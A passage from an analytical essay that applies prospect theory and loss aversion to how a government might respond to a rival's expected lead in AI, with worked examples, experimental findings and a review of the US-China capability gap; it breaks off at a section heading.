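# Prospect Theory and Loss Aversion in State Decisions Facing a Rival's Technological Lead

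## The choice facing a state that expects to fall behind in AI

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. They proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point and often take larger risks to avoid a loss than to win a gain. Since the early 1990s, political scientists have used the theory to explain why governments that think they are losing ground sometimes take gambles that look reckless from outside.

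A government that believes a rival will soon hold a lasting advantage in artificial intelligence (AI) faces this type of choice. It can accept the decline and bargain from a weaker position. Or it can try to prevent the rival's lead, for example with a cyberattack, a strike on data centres, or a crash programme at home that skips safety work. That could leave it much worse off than if it had done nothing.

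Most technological leads fade as rivals copy the leader. Some theorists think AI could differ because AI systems can help to build better ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the feared scenario. A state or company first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Copies of that system then speed up research on software and chips, and each generation helps to design the next, so a country that began slightly ahead is soon far ahead. It might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. With that lead, it could, for instance, neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by locating its missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by building a defence that stops every missile.

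Not everyone accepts this. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures to defeat such schemes even if a superhuman AI designs them. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. But leaders can feel threatened while the argument is unsettled, and their decisions will depend on what they believe.

### Where the United States and China stand in late 2026

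The United States leads China in AI by a margin that analysts usually measure in months. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier of AI capabilities since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer and smaller figure. It compares the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. An American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best American model by December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. This is an imperfect comparison of China with the United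 States, because Chinese companies also keep some models closed and laboratories in either country may hold stronger systems in private.

The same gap can look large or small depending on the yardstick. Raschka's measure put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November; the other 29 days passed before he measured again. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that the model scored 55 on a different index, ahead of every American model except one, which scored 58. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Some months earlier, US government evaluators had tested an older Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and judged it roughly eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented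 this result as a sign that China was losing ground. Newer models have since made the evaluators' official judgment out of date.

Either the United States or China could be the state that expects to fall behind. Americans can point to expert opinion that China appears to be erasing their lead, which Chan and Castillo (2026) report in *As the world debates the risks of AI*. They also quote the China specialist Samm Sacks, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". People in Beijing can point to the supply of computing power, which the US government tightened again in November 2026. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases but expects that to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American companies are also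 trying to stop distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both campaigns as attacks on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

Under prospect theory, it matters that an American leader would fear losing first place, while a Chinese leader, whose country has never held it, would fear that second place was about to become permanent.

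### Expected value, expected utility and prospect theory

Suppose a person with no money can choose between $450 for certain and a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and nothing on tails. An option's expected value is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The coin toss has an expected value of $500 (half of $1,000 plus half of nothing), so someone who went by expected value alone would choose it.

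Many sensible people would take a sure $450 over a coin toss that pays $1,000 or nothing. Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, explains why that can be rational. It values each sum by its usefulness to the person, and the first few hundred dollars are usually more useful than the next few hundred. If $450 is worth 60 points to someone and $1,000 is worth 100, the sure sum gives her 60 points and the coin toss gives her 50 on average, so she does well to refuse the toss.

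Now suppose that she already has $1,100 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin toss that costs her either the whole $1,100 or nothing. The toss loses her $550 on average, which is worse than losing $500. It is also worse in terms of usefulness. If $600 is worth 72 points to her and $1,100 is worth 106, she ends up with 72 points if she accepts the certain loss and an average of 53 if she tosses the coin. Prospect theory nevertheless predicts that many people will toss the coin.

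The difference starts with how people describe the options to themselves. The woman with $1,100 is choosing between ending up with $600 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,100 or nothing. If she had nothing and were offered the same prizes, she would probably take the $600. In expected utility theory only the final position counts, so she should make the same choice in both cases. Kahneman and Tversky held that people instead compare each outcome with a reference point, the situation they treat as neutral. She would therefore see $600 as a loss if she started with $1,100 and as a gain if she started with nothing.

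Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Some people would have to gain $2,000 to make up for the pain of losing $1,000. By itself, loss aversion makes people cautious. It gives them a reason to turn down an even bet to win or lose $100, and it gives a government that is content with its position a reason to leave a rival alone. People become more willing to take risks when every option looks like a loss and one of the losses is certain. The gamble then offers the only way back to the reference point, and people will often accept worse odds to keep that chance. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether leaders think doing nothing will certainly lead to decline or only might.

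Unlike expected utility theory, prospect theory also holds that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, even when they know the exact odds. They might treat a 1 percent chance as if it were 5 percent, and a 99 percent chance as if it were 95. For a government considering a strike on a nuclear-armed rival, this could favour striking, because decline that seems certain gets extra weight compared with decline that seems only very likely. It could also favour restraint, because a small chance of nuclear war gets more weight than its probability warrants.

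A risky choice is not by itself evidence for prospect theory. Suppose a leader values the loss from falling behind at 100 and can take a gamble with a 30 percent chance of avoiding any loss and a 70 percent chance of losing 120. The gamble's expected loss is 84, so a leader who simply minimizes expected loss would take it. If failure would mean losing 160, the expected loss rises to 112 and the same leader would refuse. Only a leader who gambles in the second case needs a psychological explanation, and there are no agreed figures for the stakes in AI that would show which case applies. A leader who minimizes expected loss may also have another reason to gamble, because a rising rival cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

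### Preventive and pre-emptive action, real and believed decline

Political scientists call an attack pre-emptive when the attacker thinks its rival is about to attack, and preventive when the attacker expects no attack soon but would rather fight now because it thinks the rival will be stronger later. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had moved troops into Sinai, although historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq was years from having a bomb.

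Action to stop a rival from reaching AGI would be preventive, since the rival would be training models rather than launching an invasion. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed state from doing something that looks so harmless. They also note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction while it remains theoretical. Still, they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself quickly. The time to decide could then shrink from years to months or less, putting a preventive decision under much of the time pressure of a pre-emptive one.

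Leaders respond to the shifts in power they perceive, so an imagined shift can start a war, while a real one that nobody notices gives nobody a motive to act. AI makes such mistakes easier to make. Rendall and colleagues point out that observers can count planes and missiles but cannot easily count AI, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Two governments looking at the same models may therefore reach opposite conclusions about who is gaining, and each may enter a confrontation expecting to win. A covert cyberattack could add to the danger, because a government might not know that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

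There is also disagreement about whether the two countries are racing at all. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and companies associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if this narrative becomes widely believed, which could help make it true.

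### From the psychology of choice to the conduct of states

Prospect theory entered the study of international politics through a small group of scholars. Jack Levy wrote in 1987 about declining power as a motive for preventive war. In 1992 the journal *Political Psychology* published his introduction to prospect theory and Robert Jervis's article on the political implications of loss aversion. Barbara Farnham's collection *Avoiding Losses/Taking Risks* followed in 1994. In 1998 Rose McDermott published a book of case studies of American foreign policy, including the Suez crisis of 1956 and President Carter's failed attempt in 1980 to rescue the hostages in Iran. In *Applications of Prospect Theory to Political Science*, Levy (2003) reviewed the theory's implications for American politics, international relations and law, then discussed the conceptual and methodological problems of applying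 it to politics.

A persistent problem is that historians have to work out what a president regarded as normal, whereas experimenters give laboratory subjects their reference point. Inferring from a risky decision that the leader felt a loss, and then using that loss to explain the decision, is circular unless there is separate evidence of how the leader saw the situation before choosing.

To explain a state's gamble over AI by prospect theory, one has to show four things:

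1. The state's leaders believe that a rival is about to gain a lasting lead.
2. They feel this as a loss, measured from a position that they treat as normal or as rightly theirs.
3. The feeling of loss makes them accept risks that they would refuse if they thought themselves secure or rising.
4. This tendency survives the passage from a single person to a state, with its advisers, ministries, armed forces and public.

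A state that expects to fall behind in AI will not necessarily gamble to prevent it. Its leaders may believe that the rival will pull ahead and still not feel this as a loss, if they never expected to lead. They may feel the loss and become more careful, because a failed gamble could leave them far worse off than the decline would. A leader who wants to gamble may have generals who think the plan will not work, or may belong to a group whose discussions lead it to choose something bolder than any member would have chosen alone.

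If each claim held in four cases out of five, given the ones before it, all four would hold in only about two cases out of five. The evidence for each is therefore worth examining separately, and it is uneven. Experiments on individuals bear most directly on the claim about risk, but most of them ask people to choose between lotteries with stated odds and modest prizes. A head of government deciding whether to attack a rival's data centres would have to guess the odds, with advisers who disagreed about them, and could not make the choice a second time.

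## How a sure loss makes a gamble attractive

In an experiment published in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people in Israel to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The money was imaginary, but 3,000 pounds was about what a typical Israeli family earned in a month. The gamble was worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200 pounds, but 92 percent chose it.

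When they offered the same sums as gains, 80 percent preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, although the gamble was now worth more on average. Psychologists call this switch, from avoiding risk among gains to seeking it among losses, the reflection effect.

### The value function

The 1979 paper drew the theory's curves without settling on numbers. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied them. They paid 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford to sit through three one-hour sessions, in which a computer asked them again and again to choose between a gamble and various sure amounts. Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to each student's choices and reported the medians:

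- a gain of size x has the value x^0.88
- a loss of size x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88

The value is how good or bad the outcome feels, and x is the distance from the reference point.

Because the exponent, 0.88, is below 1, the function is curved, and each extra dollar counts slightly less than the one before. The first $10 of a loss lowers value by 17.1 units, while increasing the loss from $90 to $100 lowers it by only 11.5. Losing somewhat more therefore matters relatively little to a person who is already sure to lose a lot.

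The multiplier, 2.25, is lambda, the measure of loss aversion. It gives a loss of $100 a value of −129.5, while a gain of $100 has a value of only 57.5. The students' answers about coin tosses show loss aversion more directly. To accept an even chance of losing $100, they wanted an even chance of winning $202 (again the median). For a possible loss of $25, they wanted a possible gain of $61.

### A declining state that can attack

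Suppose a government scores its present position as 0. It believes that a rival is about to pull ahead in AI for good, and that if it does nothing it will certainly fall to −60. It could attack the rival's AI programme instead. Success would keep it at 0, but failure would leave it at −100, because it would suffer retaliation as well as the decline. These scores are arbitrary, but they let the reader see how much each part of the theory contributes.

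A government that went by expected value would attack if the chance of failure were below 60 percent, since a 60 percent chance of losing 100 is as bad as losing 60 for certain. Under the value function, the certain decline has a value of −82.6 and a failed attack −129.5, so attacking is the better choice as long as the chance of failure is below about 64 percent (82.6/129.5). The government accepts these slightly worse odds because the first 60 points of loss do 64 percent of the damage that 100 points would do.

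Four percentage points is a small difference, since advisers who disagreed about whether a strike would work could easily differ by 20. A more sharply curved function would have a larger effect (an exponent of 0.5 would raise the limit to 77 percent). But Tversky and Kahneman's figure comes from sums of no more than a few hundred dollars, and nobody has a unit for measuring how sharply a government's value function for power curves.

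The acceptable risk also changes if failure could bring nuclear war. If that outcome is scored at −1,000, a state that maximizes expected value would accept up to a 6 percent chance of failure, and one with a curved value function would accept up to about 8 percent. Even 8 percent may be too high, because the curve can bend the other way near a ruinous loss, as Kahneman and Tversky noted in 1979. Their example was a loss that would force someone to sell his house.

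Curvature of this strength does not by itself explain the 1979 result. It would lead people to accept up to a 78 percent risk of losing 4,000 to avoid a certain loss of 3,000, but they accepted an 80 percent risk. The gap is wider in the 1992 data. To the median student, a 90 percent chance of losing $200 was as bad as losing $155 for certain. The expected loss is $180, and curvature alone would lower the figure only to $177. In prospect theory, the rest of the difference comes from probability weighting, because people treat a 90 percent chance as if it were much smaller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reflection pattern mainly to the probability weights, with a smaller contribution from curvature.

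### Where loss aversion does and does not matter

Neither part of that explanation is loss aversion. In the declining state's choice, the loss-aversion multiplier, lambda, is 2.25 for both the certain decline and the failed attack. Raising it to 5 would make both feel more than twice as bad, but the decline would still be 64 percent as bad as the failure, and the government would still attack at the same odds. Lambda cancels out whenever every outcome is a loss or zero. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, make the same point about measurement, that experimenters cannot estimate lambda from losses alone and have to use gambles that mix gains with losses.

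Writing on international politics often blurs the difference between loss aversion and risk-seeking in the face of losses. Taliaferro (2004), in *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk*, attributes great powers' risky interventions in distant regions to their leaders' aversion to losses of power, status or prestige. That is reasonable if "aversion to losses" means a willingness to gamble when every option looks bad. Reading it as lambda, the loss-aversion coefficient, would wrongly imply that the more loss-averse of two leaders is more likely to intervene. Vieider and Vis (2019), in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, observe that political research has focused on the reflection effect and paid much less attention to loss aversion and probability weighting. They also warn that researchers who choose which parts of the theory to use can end up rationalizing decisions after the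 event.

Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that such biases favour hawks over doves. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes a choice between losing $890 for certain and a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000. Most people gamble. Renshon compared this with the debate over Iraq, where withdrawal meant certain defeat and sending more troops kept some chance of victory. This comparison does not depend on lambda, the measure of loss aversion. His other example, arms control, involves loss aversion in the strict sense. If each side gives up 100 missiles, each feels its own loss about two and a half times as strongly as its gain from the other side's cut, so an equal reduction seems unfair to both. This makes governments reluctant to trade, and could also hinder an agreement in which the United States and China both limited their AI programmes.

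Loss aversion affects a decision to attack if success would leave the state better off than it is today. The table covers three situations and gives the highest chance of failure at which a government would attack in each. Failure leaves the state at −100 in all three, and the calculation omits probability weighting.

| How the government judges | Certain decline to −60; success restores 0 | Certain decline to −60; success brings +40 | No decline; success brings +60 |
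|---|---|---|---|
| By expected value | 60% | 71% | 38% |
| With curvature only | 64% | 75% | 39% |
| With curvature and a lambda of 2.25 | 64% | 70% | 22% |

Loss aversion has the largest effect on the state that is not declining, cutting the risk it will accept from 39 percent to 22 percent. For a declining state that could also win something, it removes a little under half of the temptation that the extra prize adds. It does not make an attack more likely in either case.

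This assumes that the government measures gains and losses from its present position. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, propose that people measure from whatever will happen if they refuse the risk. For the declining state that would be −60, so an attack would offer a gain of 60 or a loss of 40, and lambda would no longer cancel out. With a lambda of 2.25, the government would attack only if the chance of failure were below 39 percent. With a lambda of 0.5, where losses count for half as much as gains, that threshold would rise to 74 percent. Mellers and Yin connect the weight people give to gains and losses to how they feel about the sure option, and those who feel bad about it often give more weight to gains. If they are right, a leader who hates the prospect of decline might gamble because he cares more about escaping it than about making it worse, which is close to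 the opposite of loss aversion.

### How strong loss aversion is, and in whom

For decades researchers used 2.25 as the standard value of lambda, although it came from 25 students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pools 607 estimates from 150 articles and finds a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. On average, people in these studies felt a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, much as Tversky and Kahneman thought.

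Brown and colleagues compare their result with two smaller meta-analyses that found lower figures. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues fitted the same model to the original data from published experiments and got an average of 1.31 from 19 estimates. Neumann and Böckenholt, who studied how consumers choose between brands, got 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies. Part of the disagreement may come from the gambles experimenters offer. Lejarraga, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2019) describe work by Walasek and Neil Stewart, who made loss aversion appear, disappear and reverse by changing the range of gains and losses people could expect.

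Most of the early evidence also came from students, and the wider public may be different. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, surveyed representative samples totaling 3,000 Americans and paid them according to their answers. One question asked 1,000 of them to choose between no bet and an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. A loss-averse person should refuse that bet, as should anyone going by expected value, but 60 percent accepted it. Only 28 percent of a group of University of Pittsburgh undergraduates did. The 87 experts asked to predict the results were nearly right about the students but expected only 30 percent of the public to accept.

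Chapman and colleagues then estimated each person's lambda using questions that adapted to earlier answers. Between 47 and 57 percent of the public had a lambda below 1, which the researchers call loss tolerance, compared with 16 to 32 percent of students. Most of the public were cautious when there was nothing to lose, so the loss tolerance did not reflect a general liking for gambling. Only 39 percent preferred an even chance of $15 to a certain $5.90.

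The bets were small, and people staked points that the researchers had given them at the start, which may have felt like somebody else's money. Chapman and colleagues tested that explanation and found that it fitted the choices very poorly. They suspect that earlier studies overstated loss aversion, partly because some offered no bets with a negative expected value and so could not identify loss-tolerant people. This is plausible for small bets, but it leaves open how the same people would treat a loss that could ruin them. Experimenters can hardly impose such a loss, though they can offer large prizes. Students in Beijing earned about three times their monthly income in one session run by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata.

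The mean of 1.955 is not much use for predicting a single leader's loss aversion. The narrow interval around it shows how precisely researchers know the average, but the individual estimates run from 0.04 to more than 23. Education is a better clue. Chapman and colleagues found more loss aversion among people who scored well on tests of reasoning, and only 31 percent of the college-educated people under 35 in their main sample were loss-tolerant. A president or general secretary is therefore probably loss-averse, with perhaps a one in three chance of being loss-tolerant. But people who choose politics may be unusually willing to lose. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, a 2016 experimental paper, found that politicians depart from expected utility theory in the same direction as other people, but somewhat less.

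Even a direct test would not settle the matter. When Chapman and colleagues measured the same people again about six months later, the correlation between the two estimates of lambda, the loss-aversion coefficient, was 0.38, and roughly three in ten of those first classed as loss-tolerant were no longer classed that way.

Risk-seeking among likely losses seems to vary less from person to person than loss aversion does. In the 1992 experiment, all 25 students mostly chose the gamble when the chance of loss was 50 percent or more, although 25 students are weak evidence about heads of government. This gives some support to McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998), which explains risk-taking by a president's situation rather than his personality. Her approach fits a leader who sees only losses ahead, because lambda, the measure of loss aversion, then has no effect on the choice.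 It fits less well when a leader also has something to gain, because his own lambda could decide whether he attacks.

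## How certainty and small chances are weighed

Curvature raises the chance of failure the declining state will accept from 60 percent to about 64 percent, and probability weighting raises it much further. Kahneman and Tversky showed the effect of probability weighting in 1979 by changing the odds in the problem where 80 percent of people had preferred a certain 3,000 pounds to an 80 percent chance of 4,000.

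Kahneman and Tversky then divided both chances by four, which left a choice between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000. This time 65 percent chose the 4,000. Someone following expected utility theory would not switch, because dividing both chances by four doesn't change which option is better. Kahneman and Tversky called this pattern the certainty effect. People give extra weight to a sure outcome over one that is only very likely, so the 3,000 lost more appeal when it stopped being certain than the 4,000 did when its chance fell by the same proportion.

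With losses, the certainty effect encourages gambling. When the smaller loss was certain, 92 percent had risked the larger one. Only 42 percent did so when both losses were uncertain, with a 25 percent chance of losing 3,000 or a 20 percent chance of losing 4,000, even though every outcome was still a loss or zero.

### The weighting function

In prospect theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula in 1992, where p is the probability and w the weight:

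w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

The formula for losses has an exponent of 0.69; an exponent of 1 would make the weight equal the probability. The formula for gains has an exponent of 0.61, so it distorts probabilities slightly more. Both formulas fit the prices that the students put on gambles. The median student considered a 5 percent chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95 percent chance as bad as losing $84.

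The more recent *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering the decisions of about 52,000 people in 69 countries. Its baseline formula raises the odds of an outcome to the power 0.68 and multiplies the result by 0.98. The formula turns a 90 percent chance, which is odds of 9 to 1, into odds of about 4.4 to 1, or 81 percent.

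| Stated chance of a loss | 1% | 5% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, 1992 formula | 4% | 11% | 45% | 77% | 85% | 95% |
| Weight, 2025 averages | 4% | 12% | 49% | 81% | 88% | 96% |

Decision weights change fastest near the two ends of the probability scale. Under the 1992 formula, raising a probability from 99 to 100 percent adds more than five points of weight, while raising it from 50 to 51 percent adds less than one.

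Imai and colleagues estimate the average exponent precisely (95 percent interval 0.66 to 0.70), but individual studies differ widely, and the features they recorded, such as the country and the type of reward, explain only about a fifth of the variation. The way researchers ask the question matters most. Studies in which people compare a gamble with a list of sure amounts, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, find stronger distortion than studies that offer a single choice between two options. A government deciding whether to attack faces something closer to the single choice, so its weights may lie nearer to the true probabilities than the table suggests.

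### A sure decline and a likely one

The declining state faces a certain −60 if it does nothing, and either 0 or −100 if it attacks. A certain outcome has a weight of 1, so the decline counts in full, while the likely failure of the attack counts for less than its probability. With the 1992 values for both curvature and weights, the state attacks even when failure is about 76 percent likely, although the expected result of −76 is worse than the certain −60.

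Most of the rise from 60 percent comes from the weights. The weights alone would raise the limit to about 72 percent, and curvature alone would raise it only to 64. The 2025 averages give nearly the same total, 78 percent, but attribute more of the rise to curvature than to the weights. Imai and colleagues find a more sharply curved value function for losses, with an exponent of 0.71 compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 0.88. Curvature alone would then raise the limit to 70 percent, and the weights alone would raise it to 65.

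The prediction changes considerably if the government thinks it might avoid decline without attacking. The next table gives the highest chance of failure at which it would attack, assuming failure still leaves it at −100.

| How the government judges | Decline to −60 is certain | Decline is 90% likely | Decline is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| By expected value | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| With the 1992 curvature and weights | 76% | 56% | 24% |
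| With the 2025 averages | 78% | 60% | 29% |

A one in ten chance of escaping decline lowers the risk a government will accept by close to 20 points, compared with six if it went by expected value. On the 1992 figures, the government is then hardly more reckless than one that goes by expected value, and at even odds of decline it is more cautious. An adviser who persuades a president that decline is certain, when the evidence supports a 90 percent chance, may therefore do more to bring about an attack than one who exaggerates the chance of success by ten points.

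### A small chance of catastrophe

Overweighting small chances can have the opposite effect. Suppose the attack has an even chance of success. On the 1992 values it scores −58.8, much better than −82.6 for certain decline, so the government attacks. Now suppose the 50 percent chance of failure includes a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, which the government scores at −1,000. The expected result is −59, so a government that went by expected value would still attack, though only just.

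The 1992 version of the theory assigns weights starting with the worst outcome. It counts the 1 percent chance of nuclear war as 4 percent. The combined chance of nuclear war and ordinary failure is 50 percent, which counts as 45 percent, leaving 41 percent for ordinary failure. The attack now scores −92.6, so the government holds back. Nuclear war contributes 10 of the 59 points of expected loss but 39 of the 92.6 points of weighted loss.

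This caution is fragile, because with the 2025 averages the government would narrowly choose to attack. The more sharply curved value function makes nuclear war only about five times as bad as ordinary failure, compared with ten times in the government's own scores, and this outweighs the extra weight on the 1 percent chance. Tversky and Kahneman expected caution about small chances of loss only if the outcomes "are not extreme". They also reported that their formula fitted well between 5 and 95 percent, and most estimates of nuclear risk in a limited strike would presumably be below 5 percent. But the value function may bend the other way near a ruinous loss, which would restore the caution.

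Leaders may also misjudge a small chance before they weight it. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, explain that people judge a danger more likely when a warning lists the specific forms it could take. Someone who reads that second-hand smoke causes asthma attacks, lung cancer and heart disease will think harm more likely than someone who reads only that it is bad for health. A briefing that describes six ways a strike could lead to nuclear war, or six ways a rival's AI could disarm the country, might make the danger seem more likely to a president in the same way.

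### Which risks people take

Overweighting small chances and underweighting large ones produces what psychologists call the fourfold pattern. The table shows how the students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study chose. "Likely" means a chance of 50 percent or more and "unlikely" a chance of 10 percent or less.

| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Cautious in 88% of choices | Took the risk in 87% |
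| Unlikely | Took the risk in 78% | Cautious in 80% |

Individual choices varied, but 22 of the 25 students showed the whole pattern.

Prospect theory predicts that a government will be drawn to gambles when it is almost certain of losing its position to a rival's AI. When leaders see a rival's lasting dominance as a remote possibility, the theory predicts that they will give up more than the risk justifies to remove it, as people do when they buy insurance. They could accept an agreement on poor terms or build an expensive reserve of chips. They could also turn to sabotage if they thought of it as a small and certain loss, so caution about a risk does not always mean restraint towards the rival.

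A state that has never led in AI may see first place as something to win. If its chances look slim, the theory predicts that it will spend more on a long shot, such as a crash programme, than its odds justify. The median student valued a 5 percent chance of $100 at $14, almost three times its expected value. Large stakes do not seem to remove this tendency, since the students in Beijing who could earn three months' income in a session also valued 5 percent chances at about three times their expected value. If the state instead thinks it will probably reach first place, the theory predicts that it will prefer a guaranteed share, perhaps through a treaty that locks in parity.

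Two ministers can look at the same seven-month gap between Chinese and American models and expect different outcomes. One may think the gap will become permanent as soon as AI starts to improve itself, while the other expects it to stay at seven months. Prospect theory predicts that they will want different policies even if they are equally loss-averse and weight probabilities in the same way.

### When nobody knows the odds

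Nearly all of these figures come from experiments that told participants the odds. Nobody can give a president a probability as precise as 76 percent that a cyberattack on a rival's data centres will fail. Economists call a choice with unknown probabilities ambiguous, and in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg showed that ambiguity affects what people choose. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls than from one that holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours, even when they can choose which colour wins.

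The certainty effect persists when the odds are not stated. Tversky and Kahneman asked 98 Stanford students to choose between bets on a coming football game against Berkeley. One option paid $10 whatever happened. The other paid $10 if Stanford failed to win, $30 if it won by ten points or less, and nothing if it won by more. Most students, 64 percent, chose the sure $10. They were then offered the same bets without the $10 that both options paid if Stanford failed to win. Because this change was the same for both options, it should not have affected the choice, but the first option was no longer certain and 66 percent chose the other. The students knew the teams but had no official probabilities, which is closer to a government's position than a lottery is. However, the prizes were gains, and only one student in ten played for money.

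The effect of ambiguity on the weights is less clear. Tversky and Kahneman cite work by Tversky and Chip Heath, who found that people preferred bets on uncertain events in their own field of expertise to bets on chance devices with matching odds. A general who has planned many strikes might give his own estimate of success more weight than he would give the same probability on a roulette wheel, while a president who feels ignorant about AI might avoid a bet on how it will develop. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that different sources of uncertainty need different weighting functions. Nobody has estimated one for war or AI, so the 76 percent limit illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

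Researchers also disagree about why people weight probabilities. Imai and colleagues point to experiments in which Ryan Oprea removed the risk from lotteries but kept them just as complicated. People still answered in much the same distorted way, so weighting might reflect the difficulty of the problem more than a taste for certainty. If so, good staff work could reduce it. But a decision about a rival's AI is much harder than a lottery, and leaders might distort the odds more than students do.

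### Odds learned from experience

People who learn the odds by trial often choose differently from people who read them. In the usual experiment, someone sees two buttons on a screen and can press each as often as they like to see what it pays, then makes one choice that counts. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* illustrates this with a 2004 experiment. When the choice was between a sure loss of 3 and an 80 percent chance of losing 4, 72 percent of people gambled if they had read the odds, but only 44 percent if they had learned them by sampling. When the gamble was a 10 percent chance of losing 32 against the same sure loss, 36 percent gambled after reading and 72 percent after sampling. People who had sampled acted as if they gave rare events too little weight, whereas prospect theory's weighting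 function gives them too much.

In the studies Wulff and colleagues analysed, choices differed by about 20 percentage points between the two methods when one option was certain, and by much less when both were risky. Small samples were the main cause. When one option was certain, people pressed the buttons a median of 14 times in total. Someone who tries a button seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. The gap shrank but remained when researchers made sure that people's samples matched the true odds.

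Hertwig and Wulff apply this to real dangers. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests and six nuclear tests between 1984 and March 2020, and most South Koreans have learned to react with little concern. Leaders may likewise have learned to underrate the risk of nuclear war, because every crisis since 1945 has ended without one. A government that has run many covert cyber operations without serious retaliation might also underrate the chance that the next one will escalate. Warnings may not correct this, because people give a warning less weight when it follows a series of safe experiences than when it comes before them.

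Experience could also make a government less afraid of falling behind. Chinese developers have trailed American ones for years but have repeatedly caught up with each generation of models, so officials in Beijing may give little weight to the possibility that a lead will become permanent. It is uncertain how this would affect their willingness to attack, since they might underrate the danger of attacking as well as the danger of decline.

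A severe experience can have the opposite effect. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never goes near one again, even a cold one. People who lived through the Great Depression took fewer financial risks afterwards, and a leader who had come close to nuclear war might likewise overrate its probability for years.

No government has seen a rival gain lasting dominance through AI that improves itself, and there are no statistics on how often it happens. Hertwig and Wulff call a situation with neither statistics nor experience "unknown territory", which research comparing the two does not cover. Their example is Wuhan at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak, when researchers had to ask whether the new virus was more like a common cold or MERS, a far deadlier disease. Leaders judging a rival's AI would probably also make a comparison, and their estimate of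 the danger would depend on whether they thought of the atomic bomb or of an ordinary industrial lead.

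## Where the line between gain and loss is drawn

The declining state accepts long odds because its leaders measure every outcome from the position they hold today. Prospect theory does not explain why that position should be their reference point. Levy's 1997 paper, *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, calls the theory "a reference-dependent theory without a theory of the reference point".

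Experimenters set the reference point themselves, and Berejikian and Zwald, political scientists who run experiments on deterrence, count this among the benefits of experiments. When an analyst studies real governments, choosing a different reference point can change the prediction from war to restraint.

### What leaders might measure from

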